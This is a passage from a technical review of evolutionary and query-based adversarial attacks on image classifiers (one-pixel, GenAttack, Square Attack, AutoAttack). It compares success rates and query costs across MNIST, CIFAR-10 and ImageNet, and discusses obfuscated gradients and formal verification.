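A search can still miss adversarial examples, and how many it misses depends on the method. The 2023 extension compares its one-pixel success rate of 40% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 31% for particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far. The rate for CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which directions to search in, was 12%. With five pixels, the rates were 84% for the extension's method, 73% for CMA-ES and 65% for particle swarm optimisation. The networks may not have been identical, but differences this large suggest that at least some of the failures came from the search and not from a lack of adversarial examples.

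The best method may also depend on the task. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) tested a method in which candidates drift towards a weighted average of the population. It beat comparable methods in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but came last in targeted attacks on ImageNet. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) consider that too little research has examined how the search method affects attacks that use a network's output scores.

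### One pixel on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In Su and colleagues' experiments, changing one pixel was enough for an average of 68% of the Kaggle CIFAR-10 pictures, but for only 16% of the ImageNet pictures. This gap may not mean that larger images are harder to attack, because the two experiments differ in much more than image size. A third set of results shows how much the choice of pictures matters.

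| Test set | Positions | Pictures attacked | Networks | Untargeted one-pixel success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 500 per network | three | 64% to 73% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 500 per network | three | 23% to 35% |
| ImageNet | 51,529 | 150 | AlexNet | 16% |

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, expanded the CIFAR-10 test set to 300,000 pictures. According to Su and colleagues, some of these are rotated, clipped or blurred, or contain a few random bad pixels. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified pictures, but on the Kaggle set they also attacked misclassified ones, treating the network's prediction as the correct label. Networks probably classify such pictures with less confidence, which makes the predictions easier to change.

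Two of the networks also differed slightly between the experiments, so the pictures may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the average success rate fell from 68% to 30% while the picture size stayed the same. That drop is larger than what remains of the gap between the original CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet.

The fitness function differed too. In the Kaggle experiment, the search selected for a higher probability of a chosen wrong class. On ImageNet, it selected for a lower probability of the correct class and stopped once this fell below 5%. With 1,000 classes, the lost probability can spread over many wrong classes without any one overtaking the correct class. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues measured untargeted success both ways and found little difference. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 23%, 35% and 31% of pictures for the three networks, while combining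 the results of targeted attacks gave 23%, 32% and 30%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the choice of fitness function could matter more on ImageNet.

AlexNet is an older network, and its clean accuracy in this test was 57%, compared with 85% to 88% for the CIFAR-10 networks on the Kaggle pictures. Su and colleagues didn't test any other ImageNet network or an AlexNet trained on smaller pictures, so they can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of image size.

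The ImageNet search also covered its space less thoroughly. Because of time constraints, Su and colleagues kept the limit of about 40,000 queries, less than one per pixel position. An average attack used 25,600 queries on AlexNet, compared with 12,400 to 20,000 on the Kaggle pictures. The 16% is therefore a lower bound on the share of pictures that have a one-pixel adversarial example, and the true share could be much higher.

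In a February 2018 version of the paper, Su and colleagues reported a one-pixel success rate of 41% on 600 ImageNet validation pictures, again with AlexNet and the same search settings. The final version reports 16% on 150 pictures from the test set. With 150 pictures, chance alone should shift the result by only about 6 percentage points either way, so it can't explain the fall.

Neither version explains the change. In the final version, Su and colleagues converted the pictures to a lossless format and resized them by copying the nearest pixel, and they warn that such choices can affect the success rate. The average probability that the network gave to the wrong class it chose also rose from 5.5% to 22.9%, which suggests that the procedure or the kind of picture changed. If the success rate on one network can differ this much between versions of the same experiment, the gap between CIFAR-10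 and ImageNet is weak evidence about image size.

### An exhaustive search on MNIST

MNIST digits are small enough that an attacker can try every possible one-pixel change. A digit has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so a complete search takes 200,704 queries. The same search on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has over 16 million possible colours per pixel, would take about 17 billion queries.

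*AESOP* (2023) reports an exhaustive search for one-pixel adversarial examples on all 10,000 MNIST test digits, using graphics processors to test many changes at once. For one network, with ten convolutional layers and a clean error rate of 0.22%, a one-pixel change could alter the classification of 2.16% of the digits. Two other networks also had one-pixel error rates between three and ten times their clean error rates. Because the search was exhaustive, the remaining digits have no one-pixel adversarial examples for these networks.

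This makes the comparison with CIFAR-10 stronger than the one between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 rates are at least ten times as high as 2.16%, even though they come from an incomplete search, which can only underestimate vulnerability. A weaker search on MNIST therefore can't explain the difference. The share of the image changed can't explain it either, because one pixel is a slightly larger share of an MNIST digit than of a CIFAR-10 picture. But a grey pixel has one value to change instead of three, and the networks and their accuracy also differ.

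The 2023 extension found higher one-pixel success rates on MNIST, between 4% and 10%. Its networks had accuracies of 96% to 99% on unmodified images, and the least accurate was the easiest to fool. An incomplete search can't find more adversarial examples than exist, so the higher rates must come from differences in the networks or from small samples.

The exhaustive search also shows that vulnerable pixels tend to lie next to each other, mostly near the centre of the digit, and that a wide range of brightness values usually works. Checking every second pixel in each direction would take a quarter of the queries and still find about 95% of the attacks. Checking only one brightness value in five would find 99%. A search therefore doesn't have to hit one exact pixel and value, which helps explain why a few hundred starting candidates can be enough.

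### Four to sixteen pixels on ImageNet

Su and colleagues didn't try more than one pixel on ImageNet. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) used differential evolution to change 4, 9 or 16 pixels. They attacked four models that match pictures with text descriptions (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT) and two ordinary ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50 and VAN). They altered each picture after it had been resized to the model's input size, so that differences in resizing wouldn't affect the results.

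| Model | Input size | 4 pixels | 9 pixels | 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 289 × 289 | 0.0048% | 0.0108% | 0.0192% |
| The other five | 224 × 224 | 0.0080% | 0.0179% | 0.0319% |

The table gives the share of the picture that each attack changes. One pixel is 0.098% of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture. Botocan and colleagues give this figure as 10.24%, which is an error. Even their 16-pixel attack therefore changes a smaller share of the picture than a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10.

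They tested scattered pixels as well as pixels arranged in a row, column, diagonal or square patch. A 16-pixel patch fooled ALIGN in 99% of untargeted attacks. The other three text-matching models and both ordinary classifiers were most vulnerable to scattered pixels. ALIGN processes images with a convolutional network. The network's filters combine neighbouring pixels, which may be why a patch works well on it.

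The ALIGN result also shows that the scattered-pixel search missed solutions. A 16-pixel scattered attack may use any 16-pixel patch, so a perfect scattered attack could never do worse than a patch attack. Restricting the search to patches made good solutions easier to find. The position of one corner fixes the positions of all the other pixels, so the patch search chooses only 50 numbers, compared with 80 for scattered pixels.

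Overall, the text-matching models were easier to fool than the ordinary classifiers. Botocan and colleagues suspect that this is because of how the text-matching models are trained. Those models were also less accurate on clean pictures, scoring 32% to 70%, while the ordinary classifiers scored about 80%. Five of the six models take inputs of the same size, so image size can't explain the differences among those five.

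An attacker who knows the network's internals can use gradients to choose the pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats every few-pixel attack as a search over which pixels to change and what values to give them. It criticises Sparse-RS, a gradient-free random search, for choosing pixels blindly and filling them with random values. Its own attack uses the gradient to propose changes, then checks the network's actual loss to decide whether to keep each one.

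The loss check is useful because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, while few-pixel attacks make large ones. The paper measured how reliable the gradient is during attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet models. On ImageNet models that resist attacks, the pixels ranked highest by gradient were unreliable choices. The attack therefore picks pixels somewhat at random from the ranking instead of always taking the top ones. Even an attacker who can see the gradient may therefore miss the best few pixels in a large image.

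### Pixel count and pixel share

The same number of pixels makes up a much smaller share of a larger image. One pixel in a CIFAR-10 image takes up the same share as about 50 pixels in a 227 by 227 image. The table compares untargeted results by the number of pixels changed and by the share of the image they make up.

| Attack | Pixels | Share of the picture | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, exhaustive search | 1 | 0.13% | 2% |
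| MNIST, adaptive differential evolution | 5 | 0.64% | 51% to 60% |
| Original CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues | 1 | 0.098% | 23% to 35% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive differential evolution | 5 | 0.49% | 83% to 84% |
| ImageNet (AlexNet), Su and colleagues | 1 | 0.0019% | 16% |
| ImageNet (ALIGN), patch, Botocan and colleagues | 16 | 0.019% | 99% |

Neither the number of pixels changed nor their share of the image predicts success across the datasets. One-pixel attacks succeed most often on CIFAR-10, whose images are the middle size. The ALIGN attack changes a fifth as large a share of the image as a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, yet succeeds about three times as often. The models and search methods differ too much for the table to isolate the effect of image size.

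In theory, the number of pixels an attacker must change depends on how the network uses the extra pixels in a larger image. If the network averages blocks of copied pixels, the attacker must change the same share of the image at every size, so the number grows in proportion to $n$. In an untrained network, each value's influence shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ and the share falls.

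Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack provides a rough check because it tries to minimize the number of changed pixels instead of fixing it in advance. It had to change about eight times as many pixels on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet images had 87 times as many pixels. This is close to the ninefold increase expected from the square-root rule, although two different networks are weak evidence for it. The ImageNet network was harder to fool in that more pixels had to change, but those pixels made up a share of the image about eleven times smaller than on CIFAR-10.

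MNIST doesn't fit the square-root rule. The same attack needed more pixels there than on CIFAR-10, although MNIST images are smaller. The exhaustive search and the five-pixel results also show that MNIST networks resist few-pixel attacks better than CIFAR-10 networks do. The number of pixels rises by less than a third from MNIST to CIFAR-10, so the difference more likely comes from colour, the subject matter or the networks than from image size.

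## Whether larger images need more queries

The few-pixel searches change a handful of positions. Other evolutionary searches may change every value in the image slightly, so they have more values to set when the image is larger. One could expect this to either increase or decrease the number of queries.

Larger images might be expected to need more queries because a larger space takes longer to explore, since the gap between a random direction and the best one widens as $\sqrt{n}$. But a larger image might also have more directions that lead across a decision boundary, so a search wouldn't need to find any particular one.

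### Why the budget matters as much as the dimension

The two effects can cancel in a simple search on a linear classifier. Suppose the attacker may change each value by up to $\epsilon$, and the decision boundary is at L2 distance $d$ from the image.

1. Divide the $n$ values at random into $k$ groups.
2. Give each group a random pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$.
3. Test each pattern with one query. If it moves the score the wrong way, reverse all its signs.

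If the weight vector has length $\|w\|_2$, the weights in one group have a length of about $\|w\|_2/\sqrt{k}$, and the group's pattern moves the score by about $0.8\,\epsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{k}$ on average. All $k$ groups together move it by $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{k}\,\|w\|_2$. Reaching the boundary takes a movement of $d\,\|w\|_2$, so the attacker needs about

$$k \approx 1.6\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

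queries. The input dimension has dropped out. Each query finds a smaller share of the best direction when $n$ is large, but a fixed L-infinity budget also allows a longer perturbation, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

Image size can still matter through $d$. In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the L2 length needed grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 between 64 and 400 pixels a side. By this formula, the number of queries would rise by a factor of about 2 to 7, while $n$ rises 39-fold. With a fixed L2 budget, however, $\epsilon$ has to shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of queries grows in proportion to $n$ if $d$ stays the same.

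### A genetic algorithm and a particle swarm

Two groups ran whole-image searches on all three datasets. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm. The search starts with six copies of the picture, each with random noise added to every value. In a targeted attack, a copy scores well if the network gives the target class a high probability and the other classes a low one. The search keeps the best copy unchanged and replaces the other five with children. Each child takes each value from one of two parents, and higher-scoring copies are more likely to become parents. The search then adds fresh noise to some of the child's values and clips the result to the budget.

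Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, used particle swarm optimisation in an attack called AdversarialPSO. Each candidate $x_i$ is a particle with a velocity $v_i$, which the search updates by

$$v_i(t+1) = w\,v_i(t) + c_1r_1\big(p_g - x_i(t)\big) + c_2r_2\big(p_i - x_i(t)\big).$$

$p_g$ is the best position that any particle has found, and $p_i$ is the best that this particle has found. The constants $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the three terms, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers. AdversarialPSO uses only the sign of each velocity entry, to decide whether to raise or lower the corresponding value. After it finds an adversarial example, it uses more queries to remove unnecessary changes.

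| Attack | Dataset | L-infinity budget | Images | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack, targeted | MNIST | 0.3 | 1,000 | 100% | 996 (median) |
| GenAttack, targeted | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 96.5% | 804 (median) |
| GenAttack, targeted | ImageNet | 0.05 | 100 | 100% | 11,081 (median) |
| GenAttack without query-saving measures, targeted | ImageNet | 0.05 | 100 | 100% | 97,493 (median) |
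| AdversarialPSO, untargeted | MNIST | 0.5, can double | 1,000 | 96.3% | 593 (mean) |
| AdversarialPSO, untargeted | CIFAR-10 | 0.05, can double | 1,000 | 99.6% | 1,224 (mean) |
| AdversarialPSO, untargeted | ImageNet | not stated | 150 | 82% | 2,833 (mean) |

The two attacks can't be compared because only one is targeted, and because one result is a mean and the other a median. A few very long searches raise a mean much more than a median. The MNIST rows aren't comparable with the rest because their budgets are at least six times as large. AdversarialPSO's starting limit of 0.5 on MNIST is large enough to turn a digit uniformly grey, and the limit doubles after every five rounds without progress.

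The fairest comparison in the table is between GenAttack's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rows, which share a budget and a goal. Attacks on ImageNet took 14 times as many queries as attacks on CIFAR-10, or 121 times as many without the query-saving measures, while the number of input values rose 87-fold. But Alzantot and colleagues chose each target at random from nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and from 999 on ImageNet. In Rony and colleagues' gradient attacks on similar networks, the hardest target was three times as far away on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Tripling $d$ in the formula above multiplies the queries by nine, so distance could account for much of the 14-fold rise.

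AdversarialPSO needed only 2.3 times as many queries on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but it failed on 18% of the ImageNet pictures. It stopped after 20 rounds without improvement, and it used 20 particles on ImageNet instead of 10. Its successful ImageNet perturbations had an average L2 length of 3.83, against 1.41 on CIFAR-10, although the change per value was smaller.

In Mosli and colleagues' tests on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the results depended heavily on swarm size and budget. With a budget of 0.15, a swarm of 10 particles succeeded on 63% of the pictures with an average of 215 queries, and a swarm of 100 succeeded on 96% with an average of 1,618. Halving the budget to 0.075 lowered the larger swarm's success rate to 83% and raised its average to 2,764 queries. Mosli and colleagues turned off the doubling of the limit and the final clean-up for these tests.

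The success rate also depends on the query limit. GenAttack reached 100% on ImageNet with a limit of a million queries, but when Mosli and colleagues ran it with a limit of 30,000, it succeeded on about 75% of their pictures.

Counting queries only for successful attacks can hide how hard a dataset is to attack. Alzantot and colleagues also tested ZOO, an older attack that estimates the gradient by slightly changing input values and measuring how the scores change. A full estimate takes two queries per value, which is 1,568 on MNIST and 536,406 on a 299 by 299 photograph, so ZOO normally updates a few values at a time. Its successful attacks took a median of about 2.1 million queries on MNIST and 2.6 million on ImageNet, a modest difference, but it succeeded on 98% of the digits and only 18% of the photographs.

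### The same budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A later comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the dataset, because it used the same three network designs and the same L-infinity budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) ran untargeted attacks on 200 correctly classified images from each dataset. They compared their own method, QuEry Attack, which evolves a population of 70 candidates, with Square Attack, a random search that keeps a single candidate and changes one square patch at a time.

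The table gives the median number of queries at a budget of 6/255, with success rates in brackets.

| Network | QuEry, CIFAR-10 | QuEry, ImageNet | Square, CIFAR-10 | Square, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 428 (91.0%) | 276 (99.5%) | 776 (95.5%) | 263 (99.0%) |
| ResNet-50 | 565 (99.0%) | 211 (100%) | 449 (87.0%) | 248 (99.0%) |
| VGG-16 | 741 (95.5%) | 77 (100%) | 890 (88.5%) | 86 (100%) |

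With every network, both attacks needed fewer queries and had a higher success rate on ImageNet. This is the reverse of GenAttack's result, and it is evidence against the idea that larger images always need more queries.

However, the equal budget favours the attacker on ImageNet. At 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 6/255 allows seven times the L2 length it does on CIFAR-10. To match the CIFAR-10 length, the ImageNet budget would have to be less than 1/255, which is one step of an 8-bit image. The study does not include this comparison, but the formula above suggests that it would favour attackers on CIFAR-10.

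At larger budgets the difference nearly disappears, because both datasets become very easy to attack. QuEry Attack begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour value in a stripe by the full budget. At 24/255, the median on both datasets was one or two queries, so these stripes alone fooled the network on many pictures. On MNIST, a budget of 60/255 gave a median of 72 queries and a success rate of 93.5%.

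Processing the picture before classification changes which dataset needs more queries. Lapid and colleagues tested three such defences on Inception-v3, again at 6/255. QuEry Attack needed 287 queries on CIFAR-10 and 311 on ImageNet with JPEG compression, 72 and 145 with fewer colour levels, and 6 and 144 with smoothing. The smoothing averaged over a window five pixels wide, which blurs a 32-pixel picture far more than a photograph. This probably explains why the attack needed so few queries on the smoothed CIFAR-10 pictures.

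Some of the success rates look unreliable. Square Attack fooled the CIFAR-10 Inception-v3 on 95.5% of images at 6/255 but on only 89.5% at 24/255, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Unlike the two main attacks, AdversarialPSO needed more queries on ImageNet (285) than on CIFAR-10 (223). Because of technical difficulties, Lapid and colleagues ran it only on the networks it was written for, so its CIFAR-10 figure comes from a different network than the other attacks' figures.

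### Searching in fewer dimensions

An attacker doesn't have to search all $n$ values separately. The simplest shortcut is to divide the picture into square tiles and give every pixel in a tile the same change. A 224 by 224 photograph divides into $28 \times 28 = 784$ tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, as many as an MNIST digit has pixels. With three colours, the attacker has to choose 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528, which is 64 times fewer.

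If a digit is enlarged by copying each pixel into a block, and the network averages each block, then a search over tiles that match the blocks needs no more queries than a search on the original. Photographs have detail inside each tile, so searching over tiles rules out some perturbations that might have worked.

GenAttack evolves a small grid of noise and enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation. This produces smooth patterns (low spatial frequencies), in which neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. The ImageNet setting was 96, which apparently means a 96 by 96 grid and would reduce the number of values to search from 268,203 to 27,648. The smaller grid and a rule that reduces mutation when the search stalls together cut the median number of queries by a factor of 8.8, but Alzantot and colleagues didn't report their separate effects.

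Success stayed at 100% despite the smaller search space. Godfrey and colleagues' rule implies that keeping a random tenth of the directions should raise the L2 length needed about threefold. Either the budget of 0.05 was large enough to allow this increase, or smooth patterns are more useful than random ones.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) picks a square at a random position at each step instead of fixing its tiles in advance. For each colour separately, it randomly chooses the upper or lower limit of the budget and moves all the square's pixels to that limit. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class shrinks. Considering only the two limits loses little, because successful L-infinity perturbations usually lie there anyway.

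The side of the square is the whole number closest to $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$, where $w$ is the width of the picture and $p$ is the share of the picture to change. This share halves at set points in the search. The table gives the side lengths for a limit of 10,000 queries and a starting share of 10%, the value Lapid and colleagues used.

| Steps completed | Share of the picture | Side at 32 × 32 | Side at 224 × 224 |
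|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 71 |
| 10 | 5% | 7 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 5 | 35 |
| 200 | 1.25% | 4 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.625% | 3 | 18 |

About ten squares of the initial size cover either the smaller or the larger image, so the early search is equally coarse on both, however many pixels each square contains. Since most of the medians in Lapid and colleagues' comparison are below 1,000 queries, many attacks finish before the search reaches fine detail.

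An L2 budget makes this harder, because a larger change in one part of the image leaves less of the budget for the rest. At each step, the L2 version of Square Attack picks two windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional filters combine neighbouring pixels. But the pattern doesn't need to be smooth, since convolutional networks are also particularly sensitive to the starting stripes, which are only one pixel wide. Covering a 224-pixel-wide picture with stripes takes only 672 choices, one for each column and colour channel. Both squares and stripes set many pixels with few choices, in shapes to which the network responds strongly.

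In *PICA*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) argue that evolutionary attacks on whole photographs suffer from the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that a search gets much harder as the number of variables grows. To shrink the search, they first use a second network, whose internals they know, to find the region that matters most for the classification. They then keep only every other pixel in that region, in a chequerboard pattern.

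Wang and colleagues compared the whole-image search with the restricted search, which has fewer variables, on 100 ImageNet pictures with 10,000 evaluations per picture. The whole-image search reduced the accuracy of ResNet-101 from 85% to 7%, and the restricted search reduced it to 0%. For Inception-v3, accuracy fell from 83% to 18% with the whole-image search and to 2% with the restricted search. Using fewer variables helped, but the whole-image search also fooled the networks on most pictures, with far fewer evaluations than there were values to set. The perturbations from the whole-image search were also easier to see.

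### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

The second expectation, that many directions work, can be measured directly. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest perturbation that changed a network's answer, then repeatedly looked for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found. They found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They also measured the distance to the decision boundary along random mixtures of these directions.

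The boundary stayed close as the number of directions increased. Its distance grew slowly and smoothly, mostly over the first few directions. The table gives the network's accuracy after every picture is moved by a fixed L2 length along its first, second, fifth or tenth direction. At these lengths, the first direction fools the network on nearly every picture.

| Network | L2 length | First | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
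|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 2 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 17.3% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 2 | 1.8% | 18.3% | 83.5% | 93.6% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 4 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 65.8% | 80.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the tenth-best direction is almost as effective as the best, while on MNIST it is nearly useless at the same length. For more than 95% of the MNIST digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. MNIST's near-binary pixels are a likely reason, because many of the decision boundaries lay outside the valid pixel range.

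A large set of good directions makes a blind search easier. A random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions typically has about 1.8% of its length along any one chosen direction, but about 13% within a 50-dimensional subspace. If the boundary is close throughout that subspace, the search can make progress with any mixture of its directions. Such a subspace also explains why crossover can work, since a mixture of two useful perturbations is often useful too.

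The boundaries must be curved to produce all 50 of these directions. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat boundaries between one class and the others, so an exact search would find at most nine useful directions at right angles to one another.

Paiton and colleagues found the subspaces with an optimiser that had full access to the network and its gradients. A black-box attacker would have to use queries to find them. The measured distances also exclude mixtures for which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, up to 60% of them for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It remains unknown whether the number of good directions grows as fast as $n$, because there are no ImageNet measurements and MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ too much in other ways to settle the question.

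### Evolving images from nothing

In one well-known case, evolutionary search was much less successful with large images than with small ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures from random noise instead of altering photographs. They looked for pictures that a network would confidently assign to a class, although people see nothing resembling that class in them.

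For MNIST, each candidate had 784 grey values. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images for all ten digits that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, each candidate had 196,608 values. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images with at least 99% confidence.

The number of values probably contributed to this. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with an indirect encoding, in which they evolved a small formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour. The image size and network were the same, but the median confidence reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as before. The formulas produce symmetrical, repeating patterns, so the gain may come from the kind of pattern as well as from having fewer values to choose.

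The task differs from an ordinary adversarial attack in ways that make it harder on ImageNet. The search starts from noise, whereas an untargeted attack starts from a real picture, often close to a decision boundary. The search also has to raise one chosen class far above all the others, and there are nine others on MNIST but 999 on ImageNet. The ImageNet score was also an average over ten crops, so a pattern had to work in several positions.

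Even with the indirect encoding, confidence stayed low for the dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, and an image that scores for one breed of spaniel tends to score for other breeds too. The other is that the network was trained on so many dogs and cats that it learned those classes better. Neither explanation depends on image size, which was the same for every class.

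## What a failed or successful search shows about a model

A successful search proves that an adversarial example exists for that image. Anyone can submit the altered image to the network, confirm the wrong answer and measure the perturbation. A failed search shows only that one method found nothing within a certain number of queries and a certain perturbation budget, so an adversarial example may still exist.

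If an attacker tries 10,000 independent random candidates and none of them works, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of all candidates would work. An MNIST digit has 200,704 possible one-pixel changes, so up to about 60 of them could still fool the network. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 17 billion, so up to about 5 million could. An evolutionary search usually does better than random guessing, but its failure doesn't give this statistical guarantee, because its candidates depend on one another.

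Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy they measure is only an upper bound. A lower bound requires proof. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives both bounds for one MNIST network at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The paper's attacks left 93.96% of the test images correctly classified, and the network's developers had proved 93.32% robust, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

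### When search beats gradients

A gradient attack can fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful, because some defences make the gradient uninformative without moving the decision boundary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can do this. It can include a step with no usable derivative, add randomness that changes the gradient from one run to the next, or chain so many network evaluations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

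Multiplying a network's scores by a constant can be enough. Suppose the correct class scores 3 and the only other class scores 1, which gives the wrong class a probability of 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but the wrong class's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. With two classes, the gradient of the usual cost function is

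$$p_{\text{wrong}}\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $z$ is a class's score and $p$ its probability. The computed gradient is therefore also zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein found vanishing gradients in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon et al. A gradient attack on the usual cost function left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. They then replaced the cost function with one in which the scale of the scores cancels out:

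$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A targeted version of this attack reduced accuracy to 41.16%, so a better cost function solved the problem without any search.

The measured robustness of another CIFAR-10 defence, by Xiao et al., depended on how the attack searched. Xiao et al. had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% at a budget of 0.031. Three gradient attacks left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34% and 79.28%. The last equals the clean accuracy, so that attack fooled the network on no images. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, left only 20.44%.

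*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this pattern, in which black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail, as a strong sign of obfuscated gradients. But a defence can have obfuscated gradients without showing this pattern. Researchers often check for five such signs, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list misses some cases.

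### Why AutoAttack includes a search

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, the four-attack suite that RobustBench uses, to work without tuning for each new defence. It consists of:

1. Projected gradient descent on the usual cost function, for 100 steps. The step size starts at twice the budget and halves when progress stalls, and the attack then resumes from the best image so far.
2. The same method with the scale-free cost function, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
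3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which uses gradients to look for the shortest perturbation that reaches each of the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, untargeted, with one run of 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack combines different kinds of attack because each one can fail badly on some models, and because two attacks with similar success rates may fool a network on different images. For 48 of 49 published models without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

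The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attacks. The ImageNet model is by Engstrom et al.

| Model | Dataset and L-infinity budget | Strongest gradient attack | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Xiao et al. | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
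| Engstrom et al. | ImageNet, 4/255 | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models. On the ImageNet model it missed many adversarial examples that gradient attacks found, so a failed search of 5,000 queries was much weaker evidence of robustness there. Image size may not be the reason, because the budgets and networks also differ. The targeted attacks are less thorough on ImageNet too, because their nine targets cover all the wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of them on ImageNet.

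Search doesn't overcome every kind of obfuscated gradient. Against one randomised CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to cancel the noise and reduced its accuracy to 48.81%. Square Attack, adapted in a similar way but limited to 1,000 steps, reduced it only to 78.61%.

### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Formal verification tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget changes a network's prediction. A verifier analyzes the whole range of allowed inputs at once and calculates a lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes. If that bound is positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

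Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Suppose the correct class's lead is

$$0.3 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

Each of the two maximum terms, which are ReLUs, can reach 0.2. A verifier that bounds them separately can only show that the lead is at least $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.1$, which doesn't prove safety. It can then split the problem into two cases. The second term is zero if $x_1 \ge x_2$, and the first is zero if $x_1 < x_2$. The lead is therefore at least 0.1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

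This method is called branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can produce about a million. Verifiers often run out of time on large networks.

An annual competition tests verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The table combines results from the 2026 report with those for the MNIST network described above. TinyImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel colour images in 200 classes. "Undecided" is the share of images with neither a proof nor a known adversarial example.

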